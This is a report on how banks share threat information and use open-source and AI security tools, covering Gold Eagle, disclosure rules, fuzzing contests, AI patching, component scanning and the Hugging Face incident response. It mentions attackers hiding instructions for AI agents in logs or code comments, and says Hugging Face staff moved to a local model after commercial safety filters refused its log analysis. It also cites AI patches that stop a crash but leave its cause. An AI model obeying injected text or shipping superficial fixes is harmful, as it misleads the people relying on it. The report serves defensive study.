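Vulnerability reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Staff at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the maker of the affected software under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that a bank under attack should instead use the existing incident channels.

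The White House said at Gold Eagle's launch that it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found in interviews with specialists that its value was still unclear a month later. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for it because private groups were already doing the job well. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had assigned to warn people about flaws and which has since lost staff.

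Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, doubted that the university's centre had enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Moussouris also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", because one break-in could give an attacker flaws in many products. The Treasury lacks the long relationships with researchers and software makers that the centre and CISA have built.

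Even the critics saw some uses. Moussouris thought that removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if officials did it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the maker first, but thought it important that government tell users about flaws and how to respond. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said that small operators could benefit most because they can't investigate new flaws themselves.

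For banks, the ranking of flaws is probably the most useful part, because they already learn of more flaws than they can fix. The government may know from its intelligence agencies that a foreign state is preparing to use a particular flaw, and a bank that was told this could fix that flaw first. A longer list of flaws would help little.

Public evidence shows that Gold Eagle is operating, but not that it gets flaws fixed sooner. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline so that they could measure the results later. They could compare how long makers take to patch flaws that come through Gold Eagle with how long they take to patch similar flaws that researchers report directly.

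### The secret that leaked before the patch

The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 illustrate how hard it is to decide whom to tell. Irei reported that word got out before the patches were ready, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it. In this case, attackers were trying to exploit the flaws four days before the patches were released, though defenders may have found those first attempts only later, when they searched old records. If someone had noticed the attempts at once, the case for an early warning would have been strong.

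A software maker can privately warn a few important users about a flaw before telling everyone else, but each extra person who knows could leak it. As a rough calculation, suppose an early warning protects 1,000 important servers for four days, or 4,000 server-days, while a leak exposes 100,000 other servers for two extra days, or 200,000 server-days. If all servers matter equally, the warning is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 2%. If each important server matters as much as 20 ordinary ones, that threshold rises to 40%. The case for warning banks early therefore depends on how much more damage a break-in would do at a bank than at an ordinary website. The case is also stronger once attackers know about the flaw, because they then learn less from a leak.

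The maker could instead warn everyone without giving details. This is riskier than it used to be, because even the name of the affected feature narrows the search for the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes. A filter rule reveals even more, since it describes the request it blocks.

A bank that hears a rumour like the one about PHP can act without knowing the details, as long as it knows which of its services use PHP. It can take those services off the internet or limit who can reach them, much as the large websites did.

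Better sharing would not have solved everything. Ferreira reported that PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If so, the people who could fix it knew about it long before the crisis and still had not fixed it in time.

### Reports to the authorities

Three sets of deadlines matter most for banks in the EU and the United States.

| Rule | Who must report to whom | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
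|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | Banks to their national authority | First notice within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the latest update | In force since January 2025 |
| US: banking regulators' notification rule | Banks to their main federal regulator | 36 hours after deciding that a sufficiently serious incident has happened | In force since 2022 |
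| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure firms to CISA | 72 hours for substantial incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Final rule still under White House review |

The American 36-hour limit starts only when the bank decides that the incident is serious enough to report, so a slow investigation also delays the report. DORA's 24-hour limit allows less of this delay.

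Neither is fast enough to stop an attack that is spreading. In the example of ten banks, the attacker would reach nine within DORA's 24-hour limit. Reports are more useful afterwards. A regulator with four similar reports can warn other banks about the method, and a central bank that knows why payments have stopped can decide whether to lend.

Banks receive less of this information than they could. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) examined incidents involving AI in financial trading and found that regulators typically send senior managers confidential advisories that rarely become public. The same practice limits what banks can learn from cyber incidents. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a vulnerability that is still open. DORA requires the European supervisory authorities to publish an anonymised yearly summary, which is useful for planning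 but comes far too late for updating filters.

The third rule in the table is overdue. Congress passed the act in 2022, and CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. In July 2026, the agency expected to finish it in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there in late November.

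Financial firms have asked for exemptions because they already report to banking regulators, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Their objection is reasonable, because a security team that writes three versions of the same report during an attack has less time to stop it. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single report that the authorities share with each other would address most of the objection and still keep CISA informed.

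In the meantime, CISA has expanded its voluntary incident reporting form to cover attackers' techniques, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). This is a sensible addition because information about techniques stays useful for longer than the addresses attackers use.

### A legal shield that keeps expiring

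A bank's lawyers may worry that sharing a warning will lead to a lawsuit, a fine or an accusation of colluding with competitors. DORA addresses this by expressly allowing financial firms to exchange information about threats in trusted groups, as long as they protect sensitive data and respect privacy and competition law. It does not give firms general immunity, and they must tell their authorities when they join such a group.

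American law goes further: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts firms from antitrust law when they share information about threats and defences, and shields them from liability if they follow the act's conditions. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the act doesn't require firms to share information or to act on what others share. Information that firms give the government under the act is also exempt from public-records requests, and regulators can't use it against them, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

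The act's protections have lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended them to 30 September and later to 11 December. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the act again and fund the government until 19 March 2027. Congress had not passed the bill as of that day.

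A longer renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law has support from both parties and the White House. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants it to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul's term as chair is ending, and his expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

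A lapse would also affect Gold Eagle. The Record reports that a senior official said the 2015 act makes the clearing house possible. Wiley Rein advises firms unsure whether the act covers them to look for protection in contracts or in the terms of the programme they join. This is a nuisance for a bank with a large legal department, but a small bank may decide not to take part.

The act also predates today's AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason firms hesitate to share information about AI tools. In December, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the government was worried it didn't know enough about growing threats. Banks will respond better to a regulator's invitation to speak freely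 if the law clearly stops the regulator from using their answers against them.

### Banks that only listen, and banks that can't act

Legal protection removes one obstacle to sharing warnings about attacks, but it doesn't give banks a reason to share them. The bank that writes a warning does the work and risks embarrassment, while other banks get most of the benefit. It may also fear that its deposits will fall, as they did at South Korea's largest lenders after the autumn breaches. Each bank is therefore tempted to read other banks' warnings without sending its own.

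It makes more sense for a sharing group to expect regular contributions from large banks and let small ones read without contributing than to require every member to contribute. That requirement would shut out small banks, which see fewer attacks and have fewer people to analyse them. Anonymous warnings also help, as does an authority that removes names from compulsory reports and quickly passes on the useful parts.

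Many small banks receive more threat information than they can use. If 200 indicators arrive in a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. A bank with one security engineer will ignore most of them or block addresses without checking, which may shut out customers. The companies that run small banks' firewalls and core systems are better placed to act, since one engineer there can protect hundreds of banks with the same change. Sharing groups should therefore admit these suppliers, and senders should label warnings so that banks can forward them to the suppliers.

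The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to limit the sharing of unpatched flaws than of indicators. Attackers who learn that banks have blocked an address will move to another, which is annoying but not disastrous for the banks, whereas a list of unpatched flaws gives them new ways in. It therefore makes sense to send indicators to as many defenders as possible, but to share unpatched flaws only with the few people who can fix them or shield the affected systems.

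### What anyone has measured

CNAS argues that the 2015 act has "demonstrably strengthened" American defences by giving firms the confidence to share. The act's lapses were a rough test of that claim. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence. He said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

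This is weak evidence that legal protection matters less than its supporters believe. The longest lapse lasted only six weeks, existing groups had their contracts and habits in place, and many firms probably expected Congress to renew the law. A permanent lapse could do more harm. Daniel was also describing how much firms shared, not how many attacks the sharing stopped.

Aviation is a more encouraging example. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. Gupta and colleagues credit this system with part of a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. Aircraft and training improved over the same period, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to reporting. Criminals also adapt to defences, unlike bad weather, and will try another address when one is blocked. Aviation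 is therefore a better guide to sharing incident reports and lessons than to sharing indicators such as addresses.

Banks could collect better evidence on how much sharing helps with tools they already have. MISP lets a recipient record a "sighting" each time a shared indicator appears on its own network. A sharing group could count how many banks blocked an attack after a warning, how many had seen the same attacker before the warning arrived, and how many hours each step took. Some blocked attempts would have failed anyway, so the count would overstate the number of break-ins prevented. But the group would learn whether warnings usually arrive before the attacker does.

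## What can open-source security tools do for a bank?

A bank that gets a good warning still has to find the affected software, repair it and check whether anyone has already broken in. Free tools exist for each of these jobs. They are good at finding flaws and listing software components, but the repairs they write need careful checking.

### Two ways to look for flaws in code

A static analyser reads a program's code without running it. Simple ones search for risky patterns, such as an outdated encryption function. Better ones follow outside input through the program, from where it enters, such as a search box on a website for brokers, to where it could do harm, such as a database command. They report a flaw if nothing checks the input along the way. Semgrep and Infer are open-source static analysers.

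Static analysis is quick and covers code that rarely runs. But it raises many false alarms, because it often can't tell whether an attacker could trigger a flaw. It may also miss mistakes in the bank's own rules. For example, a page that shows one broker another broker's customers may contain no suspicious pattern.

Fuzzing means feeding a running program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. An engineer first writes a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters those inputs further. Engineers usually add sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, because it might otherwise keep running.

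When a fuzzer crashes a program, it provides the input that caused the crash, so an engineer can easily confirm that the bug is real. But fuzzers work less well on programs that require strict formats. A random change to a payment message usually makes it invalid, and the program rejects it before reaching the code that matters. Language models can help by writing valid inputs.

### DARPA's contest

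DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, with penalties for inaccurate submissions.

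Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. No single system did nearly as well as the group. The runner-up, built by the security company Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025).

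DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A "task" was presumably much smaller than a whole program, because the seven teams spent about $355,000 in all, or roughly $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found and $2,100 per successful patch, not counting the two years of work on the system.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs to see what AI added. The fuzzing triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java result matters to banks because they write many of their newer applications in that language. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Language models were especially helpful when a system had information on which lines of code had recently changed, or when an input had to follow a complicated format.

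Reliability affected the ranking at least as much as clever techniques did. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably knocked out two of the leading systems. A bank running such a system every night would face the same kind of problem.

### From build to tested patch

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, is a good example of how these systems work. Suppose a bank points it at an open-source program that reads payment messages. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) describes the steps:

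1. Buttercup downloads the code and builds the program with and without sanitizers.
2. It starts fuzzing, with an AI model writing some of the inputs.
3. When an input causes a crash or a timeout, Buttercup saves it as proof of the flaw and discards duplicates.
4. Static analysis tools map the program, so that the AI models can look up which functions call which.
5. Several AI agents look for the cause, plan a fix and write it.
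6. Buttercup rebuilds the program, tries the crashing inputs again and runs the program's normal tests. If anything fails, the agents revise the patch.

An engineer then gets the crashing input and the patch. The standalone version runs on a laptop with at least 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of free disk space, but it needs an account with an outside AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which is a problem for confidential code.

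The final tests are the weakest part of the process, because a patch can stop the crash without fixing its cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents, including the patching systems of the contest's top three teams, on 213 repair tasks in C and C++. The best three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. The success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the program also had to behave correctly on normal inputs.

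Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, so these tasks are harder than average. But in the contest, too, Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong.

In one of the failed repairs, part of a program passed data to another part in the wrong form, and an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash instead of fixing the faulty part. The same error could still crash the program elsewhere, and some inputs now produced wrong results without any crash. In a bank's ledger, a silent error like that could do more harm than an outage. Before a bank installs an AI-written patch, it therefore needs good tests of its own, such as replaying a day of old transactions and comparing every balance.

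### The contest systems since 2025

All seven teams published their code, but few outsiders could use it at first. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. By August, they described only "the majority" of the systems as largely unusable outside their original teams.

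OSS-CRS, a free framework, lets bug-finding systems such as Atlantis run on one machine. Its developers moved the main parts of Atlantis to it, taking between one and just over four working days per part. They then tested eight open-source projects, running each test for up to 24 hours with an AI budget of $50. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. OSS-CRS can also send its requests to a model on the bank's own machines, which solves the confidentiality problem of using an outside model.

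The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts OSS-CRS and another contest system, FuzzingBrain. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives later results:

| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Confirmed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, of which 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects, including PHP | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
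| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in Linux and related software, 10 in other programs | Not reported |

Not every real bug is a security problem. Woeste reports that some findings from the contest fell outside what a project promises to protect against. One project, for example, tells users to expect errors when it processes documents, so an input that causes an error there is not a security flaw. Someone who knows the software well has to judge whether a bug is a security problem.

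Trail of Bits has since put people back into the process, joining OpenAI in June 2026 in a programme that pairs its engineers and OpenAI's models with open-source maintainers. In the first week they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

So far, banks probably gain most from these systems through fixes to open-source components they already use. To run OSS-CRS on its own programs, a bank needs code in a supported language, an automatic build and at least one fuzzing harness. Atlantis handles C, C++ and Java, so it can't help with a ledger written in COBOL.

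### Tracing one library through a bank

When a new flaw appears, a bank can find the affected software much faster if it has a software bill of materials, which lists components and their versions, for each application. A free tool such as Syft can write this list automatically whenever developers build the application. A dependency scanner such as Grype then compares the list with databases of known flaws. Another free tool, Dependency-Track, stores the lists for all of a bank's applications so staff can search them together.

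Micrometer is an open-source library that Java programs use to measure things like response times. In July 2026 IBM warned customers about a flaw in Micrometer that affected one of its business automation products. An attacker could send specially written web requests that might make a service unavailable. The flaw affected versions 1.15.0 to 1.15.11 and 1.16.0 to 1.16.5, among others. An invented bank might find it in these places:

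| Application | How Micrometer got there | What the scanner finds | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-tracking site for brokers | The bank's developers chose it | Version 1.15.8, affected | Updates it first, because outsiders can reach it |
| Mobile banking server | Another component brought it in | Version 1.16.2, affected, if the list covers indirect components | Updates the other component |
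| IBM automation product | IBM included it | Nothing, unless the bank has IBM's component list | Installs IBM's fix |
| Overnight batch program | A developer copied it in years ago | Nothing, if the tool reads only declared components | Needs a deeper scan, but can wait because the program takes no web requests |
| Staff website | The bank's developers chose it | Version 1.15.12, not affected | Nothing |

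The scanner finds two of the four affected applications by itself. It can't check the IBM product without a list of its components from the supplier, and it misses the copied code. Black Duck's audits suggest that such gaps are common. The scanner also can't be used alone to determine what is urgent, because it detects which version is present but not whether an attacker can reach it.

A bank may have to search for the same component more than once. IBM also warned of a 2026 flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. The first fix, in version 2.25.4, was incomplete, so users had to install 2.25.5 or 2.26.1. With up-to-date lists, the second search takes minutes, but a bank that relied on emails to each team the first time would have to send them all again.

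Banks should also search for exposed passwords, which attackers can often use instead of a software flaw. *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Sift, a free program that looks for passwords and access keys in shared folders, chat messages and project notes. Testers built it for authorised break-ins, but a thief who gets onto a bank's network can run it too, so the bank should run it first.

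### Spotting an intruder

Network monitors inspect the traffic between computers. Suricata, which is free, compares traffic with rules that describe known attacks and can block traffic that matches. Zeek, also free, mainly keeps a detailed record of who connected to what, which helps investigators later. Encryption hides the content of most traffic from both tools, but they can still detect that a broker website has started connecting to a database it never used before.

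Log analysis programs such as Wazuh, which is also free, collect records of logins, file changes and new processes on the machines themselves and search them for signs of trouble. For example, a rule might detect someone trying stolen passwords on the broker website by raising an alarm when logins to 20 accounts fail from one internet address within ten minutes. An attacker can avoid this rule by spreading the attempts over many addresses. A second rule could count failed logins across the whole site, but it might also raise an alarm when brokers return from a long holiday having forgotten their passwords.

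Banks don't have to write all these rules themselves. Sigma is a shared format for rules about logs, and free converters translate a Sigma rule into the search language of a particular log system. The bank still has to check that its logs contain the information the rule needs. For example, a rule that looks for failed logins won't work if the broker website doesn't record them.

The security company Elastic compared its existing detection rules with a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026, and concluded that the rules already cover the kinds of behaviour involved, such as stealing login details and moving between systems. That is plausible, because the agent used familiar methods. But Elastic sells the product and made the comparison afterwards, when it knew what to look for. A fair test would also count false alarms and measure how long the rules took to flag a real attack.

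False alarms are the main limit on all these tools. If a bank records 50 million events a day, a rule that wrongly flags one in a million produces 50 false alarms daily. A hundred such rules produce 5,000. Surveys cited by Fatouros and colleagues found that about two-thirds of security teams couldn't keep up with their alerts.

### How Hugging Face used AI to read 17,000 events

The July break-in hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The company had been using language models to sort its security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, identified which login details the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of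 the usual days.

Hugging Face staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, so they didn't have to send the stolen login details in the logs to an outside provider. A bank in a verified-access programme might get fewer refusals from a commercial model, but it would still have to send any login details in its logs to the provider.

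Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a local model before an incident. This is good advice for banks, because a bank that began buying graphics processors during an attack would be too late. But preparing may be harder for banks than for Hugging Face, which already had AI specialists and suitable hardware.

Fast analysis also depends on someone responding to the alert. The intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week.

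### Running a model inside the bank

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To investigate code or logs, it needs agent software, often called a harness or scaffolding (not the same as a fuzzing harness). The software gives the model a task and a few tools, such as a file search. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the software opens it and returns the contents. This repeats until the model outputs a final result.

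If the model and the agent software both run on the bank's machines, the code can stay there. The bank should still block outgoing connections, because some agent software can search the web or send usage data to its maker. It should also limit what the agent can do, since an attacker can hide instructions for it in a log entry or a code comment. The programs that run the models have flaws too. AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, checks such systems for more than 1,600 known flaws, according to Pogorelec.

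A good harness can make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested this on real software whose flaws were not public. They used DeepSec, an open-source harness that picks out suspicious files with simple pattern searches, has a model investigate them, and then has the same model recheck its findings in a new session.

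Researchers compared a very short prompt with a detailed one that included a map of the program, showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters. A critical flaw earned five points and a minor one as few as two.

| Model | Type | Gain from the better prompt and map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Small open-weight model | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | Mid-range open-weight model | 36% |
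| Composer 2.5 | Strong, low-cost model | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Frontier model | 2% |

Each gain is relative to the model's own starting score, so the table doesn't show that the small model caught up. If Gemma had started at 40 points and GPT-5.5 at 100, for example, they would have ended at about 74 and 102. The results also come from one program, with two runs per model. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a strong model can work out a program's structure without the explanation a weak one needs.

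Models also find different flaws. Across 24 combinations of models and agent software, the researchers confirmed 265 separate security problems, and 14% of them were found by only one model. A bank may therefore gain more from running two inexpensive models than from running one model twice.

However, scaffolding can't make up for a weak model. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) also tested DeepSec with two different models on the same suspicious files. One model found 37 of 56 known flaws, and the other found only one. Before relying on a model, a bank should test it on some of the bank's own code that contains known flaws.

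Banks also have to pay for checking the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open-weight models replace a provider's fees with spending on hardware, engineers and checking. Suppose a local model costs $20 to run and reports 100 flaws, of which 10 are real. A commercial model costs $500 and reports 20, of which 10 are also real. If checking each report takes $50 of an engineer's time, the local model costs $5,020 in total and the commercial one $1,500. A local model is the better choice only if its reports are accurate enough, or if the code can't leave the bank.

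Accuracy is a problem for expensive models too. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents reported with those that the software's maintainers had fixed. The best run found fewer than 21% of the fixed bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a fixed bug. Many of the other reports may have described real bugs that nobody had fixed, but an engineer would have to check them. Some inexpensive models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did better overall than a model that cost over five times as much.

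### CyberAId, a design for financial firms

Most of these tools do only one job. *CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would combine them for banks and other financial firms. The EU is helping to fund the project.

CyberAId would leave a bank's existing log and alert systems in place and add AI agents on top. A main agent would receive each alert, pass it to specialist agents in areas such as software flaws, unusual behaviour or regulation, and combine their answers into a recommendation. Another part would draft official reports, including the first notice that DORA requires within four hours. The bank could run everything on its own machines with a model of its choice.

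The agents' freedom to act would depend on the risk. They could block a known malicious address by themselves but would refer uncertain cases to staff. A person would have to approve any serious action that is hard to reverse, such as shutting down a payment server.

Banks would also share what their agents had learned, such as detection rules, without sharing customer data. This could help small banks. But a bad rule from one bank, or from an attacker who had broken into it, could spread to all the others. Fatouros and colleagues list this as an open problem.

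CyberAId is still a design. The paper describes four planned trials but gives no results from them. The trials cover fake client orders at private banks, money laundering through payment firms, attacks on a large retail bank, and high-frequency trading. The impressive figures the paper quotes come from other researchers' tests of separate tools, so they don't show that the combination would work. A useful trial would give the same week of alerts to two teams, one with CyberAId and one without, and compare how many attacks each team missed and how long it spent on each alert.

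### What the tools need

A free licence removes only one of the costs of using a tool. The others differ a lot between types.

| Type of tool | Staff | Data | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Developers to fix findings, and someone to adjust the rules | Source code | Automatic checks whenever code changes |
| Fuzzing and AI repair | Engineers to write harnesses and review patches | Source code and thorough tests | An automatic build, test machines and usually an AI budget |
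| Component lists and scanners | Part of an engineer's time, plus an owner for each application | Package files and suppliers' lists | The build system and the bank's inventory |
| Network monitors and log analysis | Analysts to respond at any hour, and people to maintain the rules | Network traffic and complete logs | Sensors, log collection and a way to cut off a machine |
| Local AI models | Engineers to run the models, and experts to check results | Code or logs | Graphics processors and agent software with limited access |

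Component lists are the easiest place for a small bank to start, because the tools are mostly automated and staff don't have to watch them. Monitoring takes far more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees, before holidays and sick leave. A small bank will usually have to share that cost with others or pay an outside company to watch its alerts.

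## Can open-source tools offset what attackers gain from AI?

A bank can use every useful free tool and still be less safe than it was in 2025, because criminals' tools have improved too. Open-source tools seem to help banks keep up with attackers in finding flaws, but not yet in fixing them. A bank's ability to detect break-ins and recover from them depends more on its staff and preparation than on whether its software is free.

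### How to tell whether banks are keeping up

Open-source tools offset what attackers gain from AI if the banks that use them are no worse off than before attackers had AI. The tools may do this at one stage of a bank's defence but not at another.

If attackers need 30 days after a patch comes out to write an exploit, and a bank needs 60 days to install the patch, the bank is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 58 days. To get it back to 30, the bank has to install patches in 32 days. The bank then saves the same 28 days as the attackers, but this cuts its time by only 47%, compared with 93% for the attackers.

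This is mildly encouraging, since attackers who need only two days can't save many more. It doesn't help with zero-days.

| Stage | Open tools offset AI if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Defenders find dangerous flaws first as often as they used to | Share of attacked flaws that defenders already knew about |
| Fixing | Systems stay exposed for no longer than before | Days between a working exploit and the bank's protection |
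| Detecting | Staff stop as large a share of intruders in time | Share of intruders who reach valuable systems |
| Recovering | Outages last no longer, even if attackers hit more systems at once | Hours until critical services work again |

Nobody publishes these figures for banks, so the evidence on each stage is indirect.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and getting the patch to users. Anyone with the skill can help at each stage if the program is open-source, while customers of a closed-source program have to wait for the one company that controls all four. Hugging Face also expects keeping source code secret to protect programs less than before, because AI can help attackers work out what a program does without seeing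 the code.

Open tools also give defenders the same class of AI that attackers can use. Security staff can inspect how a tool works and what an AI agent did, without having to trust a supplier's description. If the tool and the model run on the bank's own machines, customer data stays there. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* treats inspection as the main point and attributes open source's success to its "being observable" rather than its price.

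Carter and Ellison add an economic argument for banks to repair open-source components together. Banks use much the same components and face the same regulators, so a bank gains no competitive advantage by repairing one alone. Carter and Ellison put the cost of shared repairs at $50,000 to $100,000 per bank, compared with millions for separate contracts. Their report for FINOS, a non-profit that promotes open source in finance, draws on a meeting of about 50 executives and specialists in London in June 2026.

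Hugging Face hosts open models and FINOS promotes open source, so neither is neutral. Hugging Face's essay doesn't compare how quickly open and closed projects fix flaws. An open project may also get no outside help, even if anyone is able to contribute. PHP's code was public throughout the two years its maintainers reportedly knew of the PHP2Shell bug.

Two figures in the FINOS report also need care. The claim that two-thirds to three-quarters of AI-written patches are good enough for production comes from a talk about open-source projects such as operating systems, and the report doesn't describe how anyone tested the patches. The best agents in PatchBench succeeded only about half the time, though on harder tasks. Two speakers also estimated that banks have 18 to 24 months to fix their flaws before automated attackers can exploit them, but the report includes no calculation behind this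 estimate, and by August attackers were already using some new flaws within a day.

### Attackers can download them too

Criminals can use the same scanners and open-weight models as banks, and the South Korean attacker used ARTEX, a tool meant for authorised testing. Attackers can also test an attack against Suricata's free, public detection rules and change it until it triggers no alerts.

The tools also have flaws. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws found by its models lists two in Suricata and three in the free virus scanner ClamAV, all of high severity. Both programs have to read whatever an attacker sends, so an attacker can use a flaw in either one to break in.

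Still, a bank can usually get more out of these tools than an outsider can, because it has its own source code and complete logs and can run noisy tests without worrying about being noticed. One good patch can also protect every bank that installs it. Withdrawing the tools would deprive banks of these advantages, while criminals would keep their copies, as they did with ARTEX. Banks can reduce the drawbacks by patching their security tools as quickly as their websites and keeping some detection rules private.

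### Thousands of reports, few repairs

Repairs of software flaws lag far behind their discovery. Anthropic keeps the largest public record of this problem, a ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. While a flaw is secret, the ledger shows only a digital fingerprint of the report, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the report.

VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". Only 15 of the fixes were new since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws.

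Anthropic's count for the same day, 2 November, is higher, at 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported (12%). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how each count defines a patched flaw. Anthropic's includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck counted only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed.

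The recent trend also looks much better on Anthropic's count. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September, so maintainers had patched 208 more by November, rather than 15. More than half of the reports on the ledger in November seem to have been less than two months old, since it showed only about 2,300 reports in September.

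Even so, maintainers are far behind. At roughly 100 patches a month, they would need more than three and a half years to work through the 4,458 reports without a patch, even if no more arrived.

Some of those reports don't need a patch. Anthropic hires outside security firms to check its findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. But the firms had reviewed only about 17% of all findings, and they count a bug as valid even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check.

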